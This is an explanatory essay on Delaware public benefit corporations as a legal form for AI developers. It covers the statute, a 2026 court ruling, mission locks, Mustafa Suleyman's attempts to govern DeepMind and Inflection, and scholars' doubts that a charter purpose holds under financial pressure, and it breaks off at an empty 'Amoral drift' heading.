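# Public benefit corporations as a legal form for AI developers, and what happened to Inflection AI

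## What a public benefit corporation is and what its directors must do

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial returns. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, enacted its version in 2013. Start-ups and privately held firms with a social mission were the first to adopt it. According to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to do so soon, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

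Several AI developers have chosen the form. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI became one in a reorganisation in October 2025. Inflection AI was one when its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. Elon Musk's xAI held the equivalent status in Nevada and later gave it up.

A developer worried about its own technology has a clear reason to consider becoming a PBC. Directors of an ordinary corporation, meaning a for-profit company with no public benefit in its charter, work for the shareholders, and a board that turns down money for the sake of public safety may have to defend that decision in court. How far a PBC's board is free of these constraints depends on the details of Delaware law. This section starts with the rules for ordinary corporations, because they also apply to a PBC wherever the PBC statute does not replace them.

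### The ordinary board

Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. A judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, restated the doctrine in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). The judge wrote that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may look after employees, customers or neighbours only so far as this ultimately serves the shareholders.

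The doctrine leaves boards wide discretion in daily business. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to most decisions that directors make in good faith, on proper information and without a personal stake. A shareholder who claims that directors took too little care over such a decision has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law comes close to recklessness. "Long-term value" is also a broad phrase. An ordinary AI company that delays a product over a safety worry can say the delay protects its reputation or avoids lawsuits, and a judge is unlikely to check the calculation. Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) argue that boards can legally and practically take account of stakeholders (the people other than shareholders whom a company affects) even when they negotiate mergers and sales, except in what lawyers call the *Revlon* context.

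The name comes from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon. When directors sell control of an ordinary corporation, they must try to get the best price reasonably available. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, on the consequence: "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". The board cannot prefer a bidder because it would treat the staff better or run the business more responsibly.

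Two things make a sale of control the moment when an ordinary board has least freedom. Its usual justification disappears: once the shareholders have taken cash and left, there is no long term in which kindness to anyone else could repay them. And courts trust directors less at such a time, since a sale can cost managers their jobs or make them rich. Judges therefore drop the business judgment rule and apply a test called enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors chose a reasonable end and took a reasonable path to it. (A stricter test still, entire fairness, looks at both the dealing and the price.)

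### The Delaware statute

Delaware's law on PBCs is in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law, the subchapter titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. The subchapter is short, so this section covers it roughly in order.

Under section 362, a PBC is a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". The heading of its charter must state that it is a PBC, and its statement of purpose must identify at least one specific public benefit. The definition of a public benefit is very broad. It covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. These include scientific, technological, artistic, religious and economic effects. The subchapter sets no minimum size for the benefit and doesn't require any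 official to approve it.

Section 365(a) contains the balancing duty. The board must manage the company in a way that balances three interests:

- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The text does not rank these interests or assign them weights. From the wording alone, it would be hard to say that a board broke the law by giving the public benefit very little weight, as long as the board did weigh it.

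Section 365(b) protects directors with a safe harbour. By law, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an AI product may have other claims against the company, but cannot sue its directors for striking the balance badly.

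Section 365(c) adds two protections for directors. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation, so a founder with a large shareholding can still count as disinterested. And if a director has no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under sections 102(b)(7) and 145, unless the charter says otherwise. Those sections let companies free directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs, with exceptions for bad faith and disloyalty. At a company that has adopted such terms, a director who had no conflict but never did the required balancing would probably not have to pay damages or legal costs.

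Under section 366, the company must give its shareholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board therefore chooses the objectives and standards and also judges the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws (its internal rules) require it.

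Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private PBC worth $10 billion, plaintiffs would need $200 million of stock. If the same company listed its shares, they would need only $2 million. The subchapter gives employees, customers, regulators and the state's attorney general no role in enforcing the duty.

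For more than a decade, courts rarely had to apply these rules. In *Drakes Landing*, where Cook also restated the duties of ordinary boards, a court considered for the first time what duties a PBC's directors have when control of the company changes hands.

The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students at American universities. At the start of 2025 it needed cash quickly, because its loan agreements required it to hold $17 million by 31 January. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered $20 million, on condition that they could convert the roughly $109 million MPower owed them into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about 85% below the price in the company's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' holding from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. MPower's board gave the decision to a committee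 of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own advisers and looked for alternatives. Holders of more than half the shares objected in writing and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the financing without one.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b). They had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence. They argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned only the shareholders' money. Cook reasoned that directors of a PBC must inform themselves about all the interests they balance, so plaintiffs who call them uninformed must address the other interests too. These plaintiffs had written nothing about them. The court never established whether the committee had considered international students. The plaintiffs had to allege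 facts showing that it had not, but they raised the point too late and without particulars.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), by two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, cautions against reading too much into the ruling. The case ended before any evidence came in, the plaintiffs had not first used their right to inspect the company's records, and a higher court could take a different view. A better-prepared complaint might survive. Still, in the first substantial test of the balancing duty in a change of control, the duty protected directors from their own shareholders' claims.

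### Adopting and dropping the form

A new company becomes a PBC by writing the necessary terms into its first charter. An existing company must amend its charter or merge into a PBC, and the shareholder vote required to do so is now much lower than it was originally. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, the original act of 2013, required approval from 90% of every class of shares, including classes that normally had no vote. Shareholders who did not agree could claim appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of their shares and the company pays them that amount. Giving up PBC status required approval from two-thirds of every class.

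Lawmakers soon thought the requirements for becoming a public benefit corporation were too strict. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a 2015 amendment cut the vote for adoption to two-thirds of the voting stock and ended appraisal rights for shareholders of publicly traded companies. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, went further and required only a simple majority to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one.

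| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal for holders who object to becoming a PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2013 | 90% of each class | Two-thirds of each class | Yes |
| From 2015 | Two-thirds of voting stock | Two-thirds of voting stock | Private companies only |
| From July 2020 | Majority | Majority | None under the PBC rules |

The same thresholds applied to mergers that would turn PBC shares into shares of an ordinary corporation. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that since 2020 a PBC has needed the same vote as any other Delaware company to amend its charter or merge.

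This was a welcome simplification for companies thinking of converting. Appraisal rights in particular had put boards off, because nobody could know in advance how much cash dissenting shareholders would demand. Veeva, which had gone public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted in 2021. But the change also made a PBC's purpose easier to remove. Shareholders who want to keep it in the charter against everyone else's wishes now need half the votes, up from just over a third before 2020.

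The 2020 act also gave directors more protection. The original section 365(c) let a company state in its charter that a disinterested failure to balance would not count as bad faith. Since the 2020 act, that protection has applied automatically unless the charter removes it. Lawmakers also reworded section 367 so that the shareholding threshold clearly covers every kind of suit over the balancing duty. The 2013 text had mentioned only derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

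### What a PBC is not

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. B Corp is a private certification that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Delaware does not require PBCs to be certified, but Section 366(c) lets a PBC commit itself, in its charter or bylaws, to an outside standard or periodic outside certification.

Most other American states that offer a similar form call it a benefit corporation, and their statutes differ from Delaware's. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) reports that almost all of them required a two-thirds vote for the main changes, as Delaware had until that summer. Nevada, where xAI held its benefit status, has its own statute.

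A PBC also differs from a charity. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to owners, and charity law ties its assets to its purpose. A PBC can raise venture capital, pay dividends and list its shares on a stock exchange like any other company, and its investors may expect a full commercial return. In Delaware, what remains of section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

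### A high offer from a buyer the board distrusts

The difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation is clearest in a takeover. Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and its financial advisers value them at $50 at most. One bidder offers $60 in cash, but the directors believe this bidder would run the business recklessly. A second bidder, whom they trust, offers $54 and promises to keep the company's safety staff.

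An ordinary board that has decided to sell must take the $60 offer. The promise about safety staff is worth nothing to shareholders who are leaving, so the directors cannot accept $6 less per share in exchange for it. They might try to refuse both offers and stay independent, but they would have to defend that as good for shareholders, and their own advisers have just valued the company at $50 a share.

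Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in 2026, he imagined directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that turning it down would have breached the directors' duties. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he said. His claim goes slightly further than the doctrine as Strine framed it, which applies once a board has decided to sell, but the difference may be small in practice when the premium is large.

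A PBC board facing the same two bids has more choices. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because pursuing price alone would contradict their balancing duty. The directors could sell to the trusted bidder for $54 or refuse to sell. To stay within the safe harbour, they would need to inform themselves about the price, the people affected and the public benefit, have no personal stake, and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Cook left open whether a court should also apply a version of enhanced scrutiny to such a sale and ask whether the directors struck a reasonable balance.

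The directors could also sell to the buyer they distrust. Section 365 does not require a board to put the public benefit above an extra $6 a share, and a board that considered the matter and accepted the higher offer would be as safe legally as one that refused it.

In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) studied the negotiations over Twitter's sale and concluded that its leaders chose to disregard stakeholders. Petrucci and Subramanian call the board's conduct "stakeholder amnesia" and find it widespread in mergers and acquisitions. Twitter had pursued many stakeholder goals before the bid, but the board overlooked them in favour of a high cash offer. A PBC charter would have freed the directors to care who bought the company if the law was what stopped them, but it would have made little practical difference if they had little wish to care.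 One sale cannot settle which explanation is right, though the silence about stakeholders that these scholars describe fits a lack of will at least as well as a legal constraint.

Rick Alexander, who ran the nonprofit advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, made only a modest claim for the form when he urged Musk to turn Twitter into a PBC. "If you want a company to be more responsible, a PBC is an enabler," he told Reuters (Kerber, 2022, *Reformer pitches Musk trendy public benefit structure for Twitter*).

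Shareholders who wanted the $60 would have remedies besides a lawsuit. They elect the directors and can replace a board that refused the offer. A majority can also vote to remove the public benefit from the charter.

### Devices that companies add

A founder who wants the purpose to survive hostile investors therefore has to supplement the statutory form with a mission lock, which is any legal device that makes a company's purpose hard to remove or ignore. The simplest is a charter clause that requires a supermajority to change the purpose, as Delaware law did until 2020.

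Stronger devices change who picks the directors. A charter can create a special class of shares, perhaps a single share, with the right to elect some or all of the board but no right to dividends. The holder is a controller, meaning a body outside the ordinary shareholders with the legal power to choose or remove directors. The controller can be a trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold the share for a stated purpose and gain nothing when the company prospers. It can also be a nonprofit. Fan and Nguyen describe OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit company this way, and attribute it to concern about AI safety.

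A controller addresses a weakness of the bare PBC by preventing investors from replacing the directors at will. But investors worry that their money may be controlled by people with no financial reason to protect it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls such controllers guardians and stresses the danger of installing them. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever given guardians the power to override investors. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians, a provision Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch."

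## The 2023 argument for building AI inside purpose-bound companies

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman argued that people who worry about AI should build it themselves, in companies with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. He had spent most of the previous decade trying to put outside controls on DeepMind, the London AI laboratory he co-founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, which Google bought in 2014. He ran DeepMind's applied work, moved to a policy job at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019, and left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

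In September 2023 Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and synthetic biology. It set out what Suleyman thought companies and governments should do. Around the same time, he described what he had already tried in an hour-long interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact.

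### What Suleyman tried at DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had some bargaining power when Google wanted to buy the company. According to the article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate separately from Google after the sale. The article gives the price as $600 million, while Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* gives it as $500 million.

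The founders also made the sale conditional on an ethics and safety board, which Silicon UK reports was slow to form. Sellers have difficulty enforcing a condition like this. Once Google owned DeepMind, the founders had no shareholder votes to replace anyone who neglected the board. They could complain, threaten to sue, or leave.

Next they tried to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. The company has no shares that could rise in value or that a bidder could buy to take it over. Warwick Business School's *OpenAI*, an article on how technology firms should be governed, argues that this form could suit AI developers and cites the health insurer Bupa, which uses it.

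Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the new DeepMind would have had a legal duty to consider all its stakeholders in its decisions. Its charter would have given it an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do). It could also have spent a very large part of its income on scientific and social projects.

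The duty to stakeholders resembles the balancing duty of a PBC, but the proposed company would have gone further by having no shareholders. A PBC's shareholders elect its directors and can vote to remove its purpose. In a company limited by guarantee, the members hold those powers, so founders who choose this form have to decide who the members will be, and a former owner might well ask to be one.

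Suleyman also spent two years helping set up an outside ethics council for Google, which the company announced in 2019. By his count it had nine independent members. They could not block a technology or investigate anything beyond their brief, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. He still considered the council a significant step because it would have let outsiders examine sensitive work in progress.

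One council member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She had made remarks that Suleyman himself calls transphobic and homophobic. Within days, campaigners were pressing the other members to resign, arguing that staying would condone her views. By Suleyman's account, the council lost about half its members in a week, and Google abandoned it. He considered this "a complete travesty".

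Wiblin argued that giving the wider public a say over AI means giving power to people whose opinions many Google employees would find offensive, and the staff had not tolerated even one such person on a council with no formal powers. Suleyman agreed, noting that large minorities of Americans hold conservative views on abortion or gay marriage and that opinion varies even more worldwide.

According to Suleyman, the council's collapse also ended the plan for DeepMind, because Alphabet's leaders expected a global interest company to bring the same trouble and "basically just got cold feet". Google eventually absorbed DeepMind completely. Despite whatever separation Hassabis had negotiated in 2013, Suleyman said in 2023 that DeepMind had, in a way, never been independent.

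This is one participant's explanation, and it puts much of the blame on campaigners. Alphabet had a simpler reason to refuse, since it owned DeepMind outright and the founders were asking it to give up control of one of the world's best AI laboratories. Suleyman made much the same point earlier in the interview when he said of outside oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't want that."

On either explanation, the founders asked too late, because they had already sold the company and needed the new owner's agreement to give it a legal purpose. The natural lesson for a founder is to write the purpose into the charter before large investors arrive, and Suleyman started Inflection as a PBC.

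Suleyman had considered other ways of bringing outsiders in. When Wiblin asked what laboratories could realistically do next, he answered, "Well, I'm really stuck." He had explored with people at Stanford whether university researchers could test a company's models, but a doctoral student who learns a laboratory's secrets may be working for a competitor two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman liked having him there but did not consider one visitor a practical form of oversight.

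He favored using the security consultants whom companies already pay to attack their computer systems. These firms have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still say publicly whether a client meets a standard. An ordinary corporation could hire them as easily as a PBC could, so this part of his thinking does not depend on the company's legal form.

### The fifth step in *The Coming Wave*

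Suleyman calls the larger goal containment, meaning society's ability to control, limit or shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. The Slovenian business site Principus has published long extracts from the book under the title *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*. In them he says containment needs, among other things, new models of governance and ownership, regulation and better technical safety. He calls them all necessary but not sufficient.

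In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman describes two dangers. If AI and synthetic biology spread without control, a small group could cause a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. If governments respond by watching everyone, the result is a high-tech dictatorship. He wants to avoid both but does not think regulation alone is enough, because legislation takes years while technology changes every week, and because governments also want to lead in the technologies they want to restrain.

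The book therefore ends with ten steps, which he asks readers to picture as concentric circles. The innermost, closest to the technology, are technical safety research, audits, and "choke points" in the supply chain that governments can use to slow development. The next circles are the makers of AI and the businesses that employ them. The outer circles are governments, international treaties, a culture of admitting failure, and popular movements. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together.

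The fourth step is addressed to critics of the technology. "Credible critics must be practitioners," Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave*. He thinks people who want AI to develop differently have to help make it, not only comment from outside.

The fifth step concerns businesses. "Profit drives the coming wave," he writes, and he argues that no safety plan can succeed if it ignores this. He wants commercial models that reward safety as well as profit. He thinks the best way forward is to find hybrid structures that reconcile profit with social purpose, and he calls for "a new generation of corporations". A PBC is one such hybrid, and DeepMind's global interest company would have been another.

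He admits that "making it work in practice is incredibly hard". Ordinary shareholder capitalism is simple because everyone knows whom the managers answer to and can measure how well they have done. Both are less clear in a company with two goals.

If a laboratory delays a product by three months for safety reasons and loses $200 million in sales, the loss appears in its accounts. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the harm the delay prevented, or even prove that there would have been any. Delaware's PBC law does not solve this problem, because each board chooses the standards for measuring its company's public benefit.

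Taken with the interview, these two steps make up an argument for building AI inside purpose-bound companies. It has five premises:

1. Companies will build advanced AI whether or not worried people take part.
2. Making AI safe requires people who work on the most capable systems.
3. Ordinary ownership pulls a company towards profit.
4. A legal purpose gives directors room to resist that pull.
5. The purpose will hold when resisting becomes expensive.

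Suleyman argues for the first three and mostly assumes the other two, although the case for a special legal form depends on those two.

### Whether companies will build it anyway

Much of *The Coming Wave* is a history of technologies that spread despite resistance. One of Suleyman's examples is the car. Carl Benz patented his Motorwagen in 1886 and had sold only 69 by 1893. Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and later built it on a moving assembly line, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines. In Suleyman's account, demand lowers costs, and lower costs attract more users. AI is also driven by rivalry between states, very large financial rewards, and a research culture that publishes its results.

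He admits there are exceptions. Few countries have nuclear weapons, which he attributes to deliberate policy and to the cost and complexity of making them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. But these efforts dealt with specific technologies, and he argues that none of them stopped a general-purpose technology, one that people can use for almost anything.

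This history is good evidence that somebody will build advanced AI, but weaker evidence that one more company won't affect how fast it is developed. Wiblin pressed him on this second point, quoting the book's call to buy time and slow down. He then pointed out that Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might soon do a training run 10 or 100 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

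Suleyman replied that the incentives to build these models were overwhelming. "Me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed," he told 80,000 Hours. He agreed entirely when Wiblin suggested that rivals would race ahead because they expected to make money, and would pay little attention to what Inflection did.

Suleyman's own proposals make this reply less convincing. The choke points in his third step, such as export controls on advanced chips, can buy time only if the pace of AI depends partly on how much computing power developers can get. Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars and was spending heavily on chips. When chips are scarce, a new buyer takes some from its rivals, and a careful buyer might do some good that way. But the new money also gives suppliers a reason to make more. The net effect of one company may well be small.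 Starting the company is justified only if the good it does outweighs any speed it adds to AI development, and that depends on how differently it behaves from its rivals once it has the chips.

His second answer to Wiblin was that a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself. He thought the nearer threat was the spread of powerful tools to people who would misuse them. He took the risk of systems escaping human control seriously but thought it was about a decade away, an estimate he called rough. The two capabilities he named as warning signs were recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself, and autonomy, in which it sets its own goals and acts without human oversight.

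Inflection was working on neither, and Suleyman said he would step back from such capabilities when that became necessary. This was a personal promise, which would bind the company after he left or changed his mind only if something in the company's structure enforced it.

### Whether safety needs people at the frontier

Suleyman described this premise as the general view of people in the laboratories who care about safety, including colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They believe they have to build the latest systems to make progress. Someone without access to the newest models, and without the resources to fix the problems they find, is "always going to be playing catchup by a couple of years".

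There is a good practical case for building AI inside such companies. Some faults appear only in the most capable models. An outsider who finds one can publish it, but only the developer can change how it trains the next model. A developer can also sell a safer design, which shows that one is possible. Suleyman offered Inflection's chatbot, Pi, as an example. Pi did not write code, and Inflection, unlike OpenAI, did not let other companies build products on its chatbot.

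He also claimed that none of the known tricks for getting a chatbot to break its rules worked on Pi, and invited listeners to send him any that did. A founder's claim about his own product is poor evidence without an independent test. But Inflection did choose to leave out features, and it presumably lost some customers as a result.

Being a developer also gave Suleyman political influence. In the summer of 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He argued that a company taking part in such discussions could make safety a priority in them and change what politicians were willing to consider.

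The view is convenient because it justifies work that many of its holders would want to do anyway. Wiblin had wondered why laboratories did not split between staff who feared AI and staff who saw no problem. He suggested that both groups wanted to build a frontier model next, and Suleyman said that was exactly right. This shared goal avoids conflict between them, but it also means that a company can employ many worried people without anyone arguing against its next model.

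The premise also conflates access to frontier models with employment at a developer. Safety researchers need access, but developers can provide it without hiring them. Suleyman himself had supported several forms of outside access, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He objected to giving university researchers access because they might leak secrets, a risk he thought professional security firms could largely avoid. If he was right about those firms, some of the safety work he had in mind could be done without another company entering the race.

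### Whether ordinary owners are the problem

Delaware law supports the third premise most clearly when a company is for sale, because directors of an ordinary corporation must then seek the best price. At other times, directors have more freedom than the argument suggests, and can usually justify a safety measure as good for the company in the long run.

Early investors in AI have a lot of money at stake. Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he and the other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company. Few investors with the prospect of such a return would want a founder to hold out for a more responsible buyer.

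DeepMind's history after the sale is more ambiguous evidence. In Suleyman's account, nobody rejected his proposals because safety was too expensive. Google gave up the ethics council after a public row, and Alphabet kept hold of DeepMind because it feared another one. Google's managers may have had profits in mind throughout, but the episodes directly show an owner that did not want to share control. A company with generous investors could still face that problem.

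A charter that frees directors from a legal duty to favour shareholders goes some way towards fixing the problem if that duty is the cause. It helps much less if the cause is that the people in charge dislike oversight, because they remain in charge. DeepMind's proposed structure would have addressed both causes by changing the directors' duties and removing the shareholders, whereas a PBC with no extra safeguards changes only the duties.

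### Whether a purpose gives directors room and whether they use it

The law largely supports Suleyman's fourth premise, at least in Delaware, where the statute's safe harbour protects directors who put the public benefit ahead of some of the shareholders' money. A founder in 2023 could not have known how a judge would read the statute, because the MPower ruling was still three years away, but the text was clear enough to base plans on.

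The fifth premise is a much stronger claim, because directors who are free to resist investors may still decide not to. Suppose an investor offers $2 billion to a laboratory with six months of cash left, on condition that it drop a round of safety tests delaying its next model. The directors may lawfully refuse, but they would then have to find the money elsewhere or close down. A closed company can no longer pursue its public benefit, so each director could vote in good conscience to take the money.

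Even trustees with no shares may give way in such a case. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique of mission guardians and add that a company cannot offer guardians incentives to pursue a goal as open-ended as benefiting society.

At DeepMind, Suleyman tried three times to have other interests weighed alongside the parent company's commercial ones, and the parent prevailed each time. That record seems to count against his argument, but his best defence is that none of the three attempts wrote a purpose into the company's own charter. The ethics board was a condition of a sale, the outside council had no power to block anything, and the global interest company was never created. Having seen softer arrangements fail, he had a reason to try a binding one. Alphabet never let him try one, though, so DeepMind's history doesn't show whether a binding purpose would have held.

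Suleyman did not expect companies to manage the risks alone. He writes of the ten steps in *The Coming Wave* that "each alone is insufficient", and he told 80,000 Hours that most of the threats in the book were for the nation-state to deal with. He proposes in the book that only certified developers be allowed to produce the most sophisticated AI systems, under licences with binding safety standards.

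The argument is strongest when it keeps to this modest claim. If legislation takes years and the technology changes every week, developers' own decisions will matter a great deal for a long time. A purpose-bound company would have to resist investors and behave better than its rivals only until licences arrived, when the state could hold all of them to the same standard. The weakness is that nobody knows how long that will take, and a company's need for money may grow faster than the law develops.

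### Others who wanted AI companies to change form

One of the creators of the B Corp certification argued in ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* that every AI company should have to become a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider its effects on all stakeholders. They also called for some additional guardrails.

One worry about Suleyman's version is that a company that gives up revenue for safety loses ground to competitors with no such purpose. A rule for everyone would address this, but only in part if it followed Delaware law, which lets each board decide how to balance profit against other interests. A competitor could adopt the form, consider its stakeholders and carry on as before.

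Warwick Business School's article noted that most jurisdictions had no statute for this type of company, and argued that B Corp certification would not protect a developer well enough from corporate interests. Partly for these reasons, it instead favoured the company limited by guarantee, the form DeepMind's founders had wanted.

Few AI developers were PBCs in 2023. Of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments that year, only Anthropic and Inflection were PBCs. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a subsidiary that could pay its investors only up to a fixed limit, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were ordinary corporations.

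## The arguments that the form is too weak, or the wrong remedy

Suleyman's argument depends on a charter purpose holding when it becomes expensive to keep. Company law scholars disputed that idea before most AI developers adopted the form, usually with bakers, clothing brands and insurers in mind. The law professor Michael Dorff defended the form in *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2023), but conceded that its enforcement was too weak to prevent "purpose washing", in which a company advertises a social purpose and then runs itself like any other. His publisher counted more than 10,000 American companies with this kind of status, at least fifteen of them publicly traded.

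The Southwestern Law Review asked other scholars to respond to the book, and most were more sceptical than Dorff. He answered them in *A Strong First Step* (Dorff, 2026). The critics disagree about the remedy. Some want a stricter duty. Others think market pressure will defeat any duty, or that a purpose is worth little unless somebody has power over the board. Still others would rather rely on governments.

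### A duty that hardly anyone can enforce

Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty, and shareholders usually sue because they have lost money. An investor who thought an AI developer was neglecting public safety would have to pay for a case that might lower the value of their shares.

Such an investor would also have to show that the directors fell below a very low standard of conduct. Directors who are informed and have no personal stake lose the statute's protection only if no sensible person would have approved their decision. Cook read this as the test for corporate waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. If a developer halved its safety testing and released a model three months early, it would gain three months of sales, so a claim of waste would almost certainly fail.

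The protection also covers people outside the board. Someone who knowingly helps directors breach their duties can be liable, and at an ordinary corporation they can remain liable even when the charter excuses the directors from paying damages. Under the PBC safe harbour, the directors are treated as having done their duty, so no one can be liable for helping them breach it. Cook dismissed the claim against MPower's two lenders for this reason. A large company that makes a deal with a PBC's board would be protected in the same way.

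Lawsuits have been rare. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the MPower ruling as the first to address the duties of a PBC's directors. The plaintiffs raised the question of balancing too late, so the court did not test the complaint that matters most to people worried about AI, that a board gave the public benefit too little weight. Simmerman and colleagues, who are company lawyers, conclude that informed and disinterested PBC boards should enjoy "significant protection and flexibility", which critics could see as the problem with the form.

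Benefit reports could make up for some of this by giving customers, staff and investors a way to judge the company. Few companies wrote them in the form's early years. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for reports from the 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of these, 23 had closed, merged or become inactive. In July 2014 Murray searched the websites of the 76 active companies that had one and tried to contact the other 24, all within a week so that companies would not hear of the study and rush to write reports. Only two of the 24 replied, and both said they had no report.

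Eight of the 100 active companies had a report. Excluding the 22 that never replied raises the share to only about 10%. Murray had expected between 30% and 60%.

These were mostly young companies under new statutes, and one told Murray that it had no revenue yet. But the statutes made no exception for such companies, and the problem seems to have persisted. Dorff, writing about a decade later, says that most states do not enforce the reporting rule and most companies do not comply with it.

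Nobody could run Murray's search on Delaware PBCs, because Delaware does not require them to publish their reports. B Lab, which certifies B Corps, objected to Delaware's looser rules for this reason. A company can also comply by reporting very little. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, recommends keeping the first reports "simple and minimally scoped for compliance", though it also advises boards to discuss their public benefit regularly.

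Dorff accepts nearly all of this but thinks the critics draw the wrong conclusion. Shareholder primacy is also very hard to enforce in daily business, yet lawyers recite the rule to boards, and companies behave as if it bound them. If a duty that courts seldom enforce can shape how directors see their job, a different duty might do the same. Dorff calls the PBC statutes "excellent reinforcement tools" for companies whose people sincerely want to pursue a purpose. By his account, the legal historian Harwell Wells similarly argues in *Changing Corporate Purpose* (Wells, 2026) that a new legal rule may not change how managers behave but can help those who already want to run their companies differently.

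The comparison with shareholder primacy is good but incomplete, because other pressures reinforce that rule. Shareholders elect the directors, executives' pay rises with the share price, and managers who let the price fall risk a takeover. No comparable pressures support the public benefit. Dorff answers that boards tie pay to the share price because they believe their duty is to shareholders, so a new duty could in time change how they pay executives. Sung Eun Kim, another contributor to the symposium, examined how companies might pay executives for social results, and cited a study that found PBCs were not yet doing so.

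Dorff also argues that stricter enforcement would have drawbacks. He worries that meritless lawsuits would drive founders away from a stricter form, and he would rather have many companies that behave somewhat better than a few admirable ones. Brakman Reiser (2026), in *A Tall Order*, thinks the public will not trust public benefit corporations without tougher rules. She points to Britain's community interest company, which caps dividends, and to Romanian social enterprises, which must spend a fixed share of profits on their purpose, but she acknowledges that such rules may keep a company from raising enough money to grow.

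His preference makes sense for bakers and clothing brands, where a modest improvement across thousands of companies could add up to a lot. It suits frontier AI less well, because there are only a few developers and the public has more to fear from one very bad decision than from slightly worse conduct on average.

### Amoral drift

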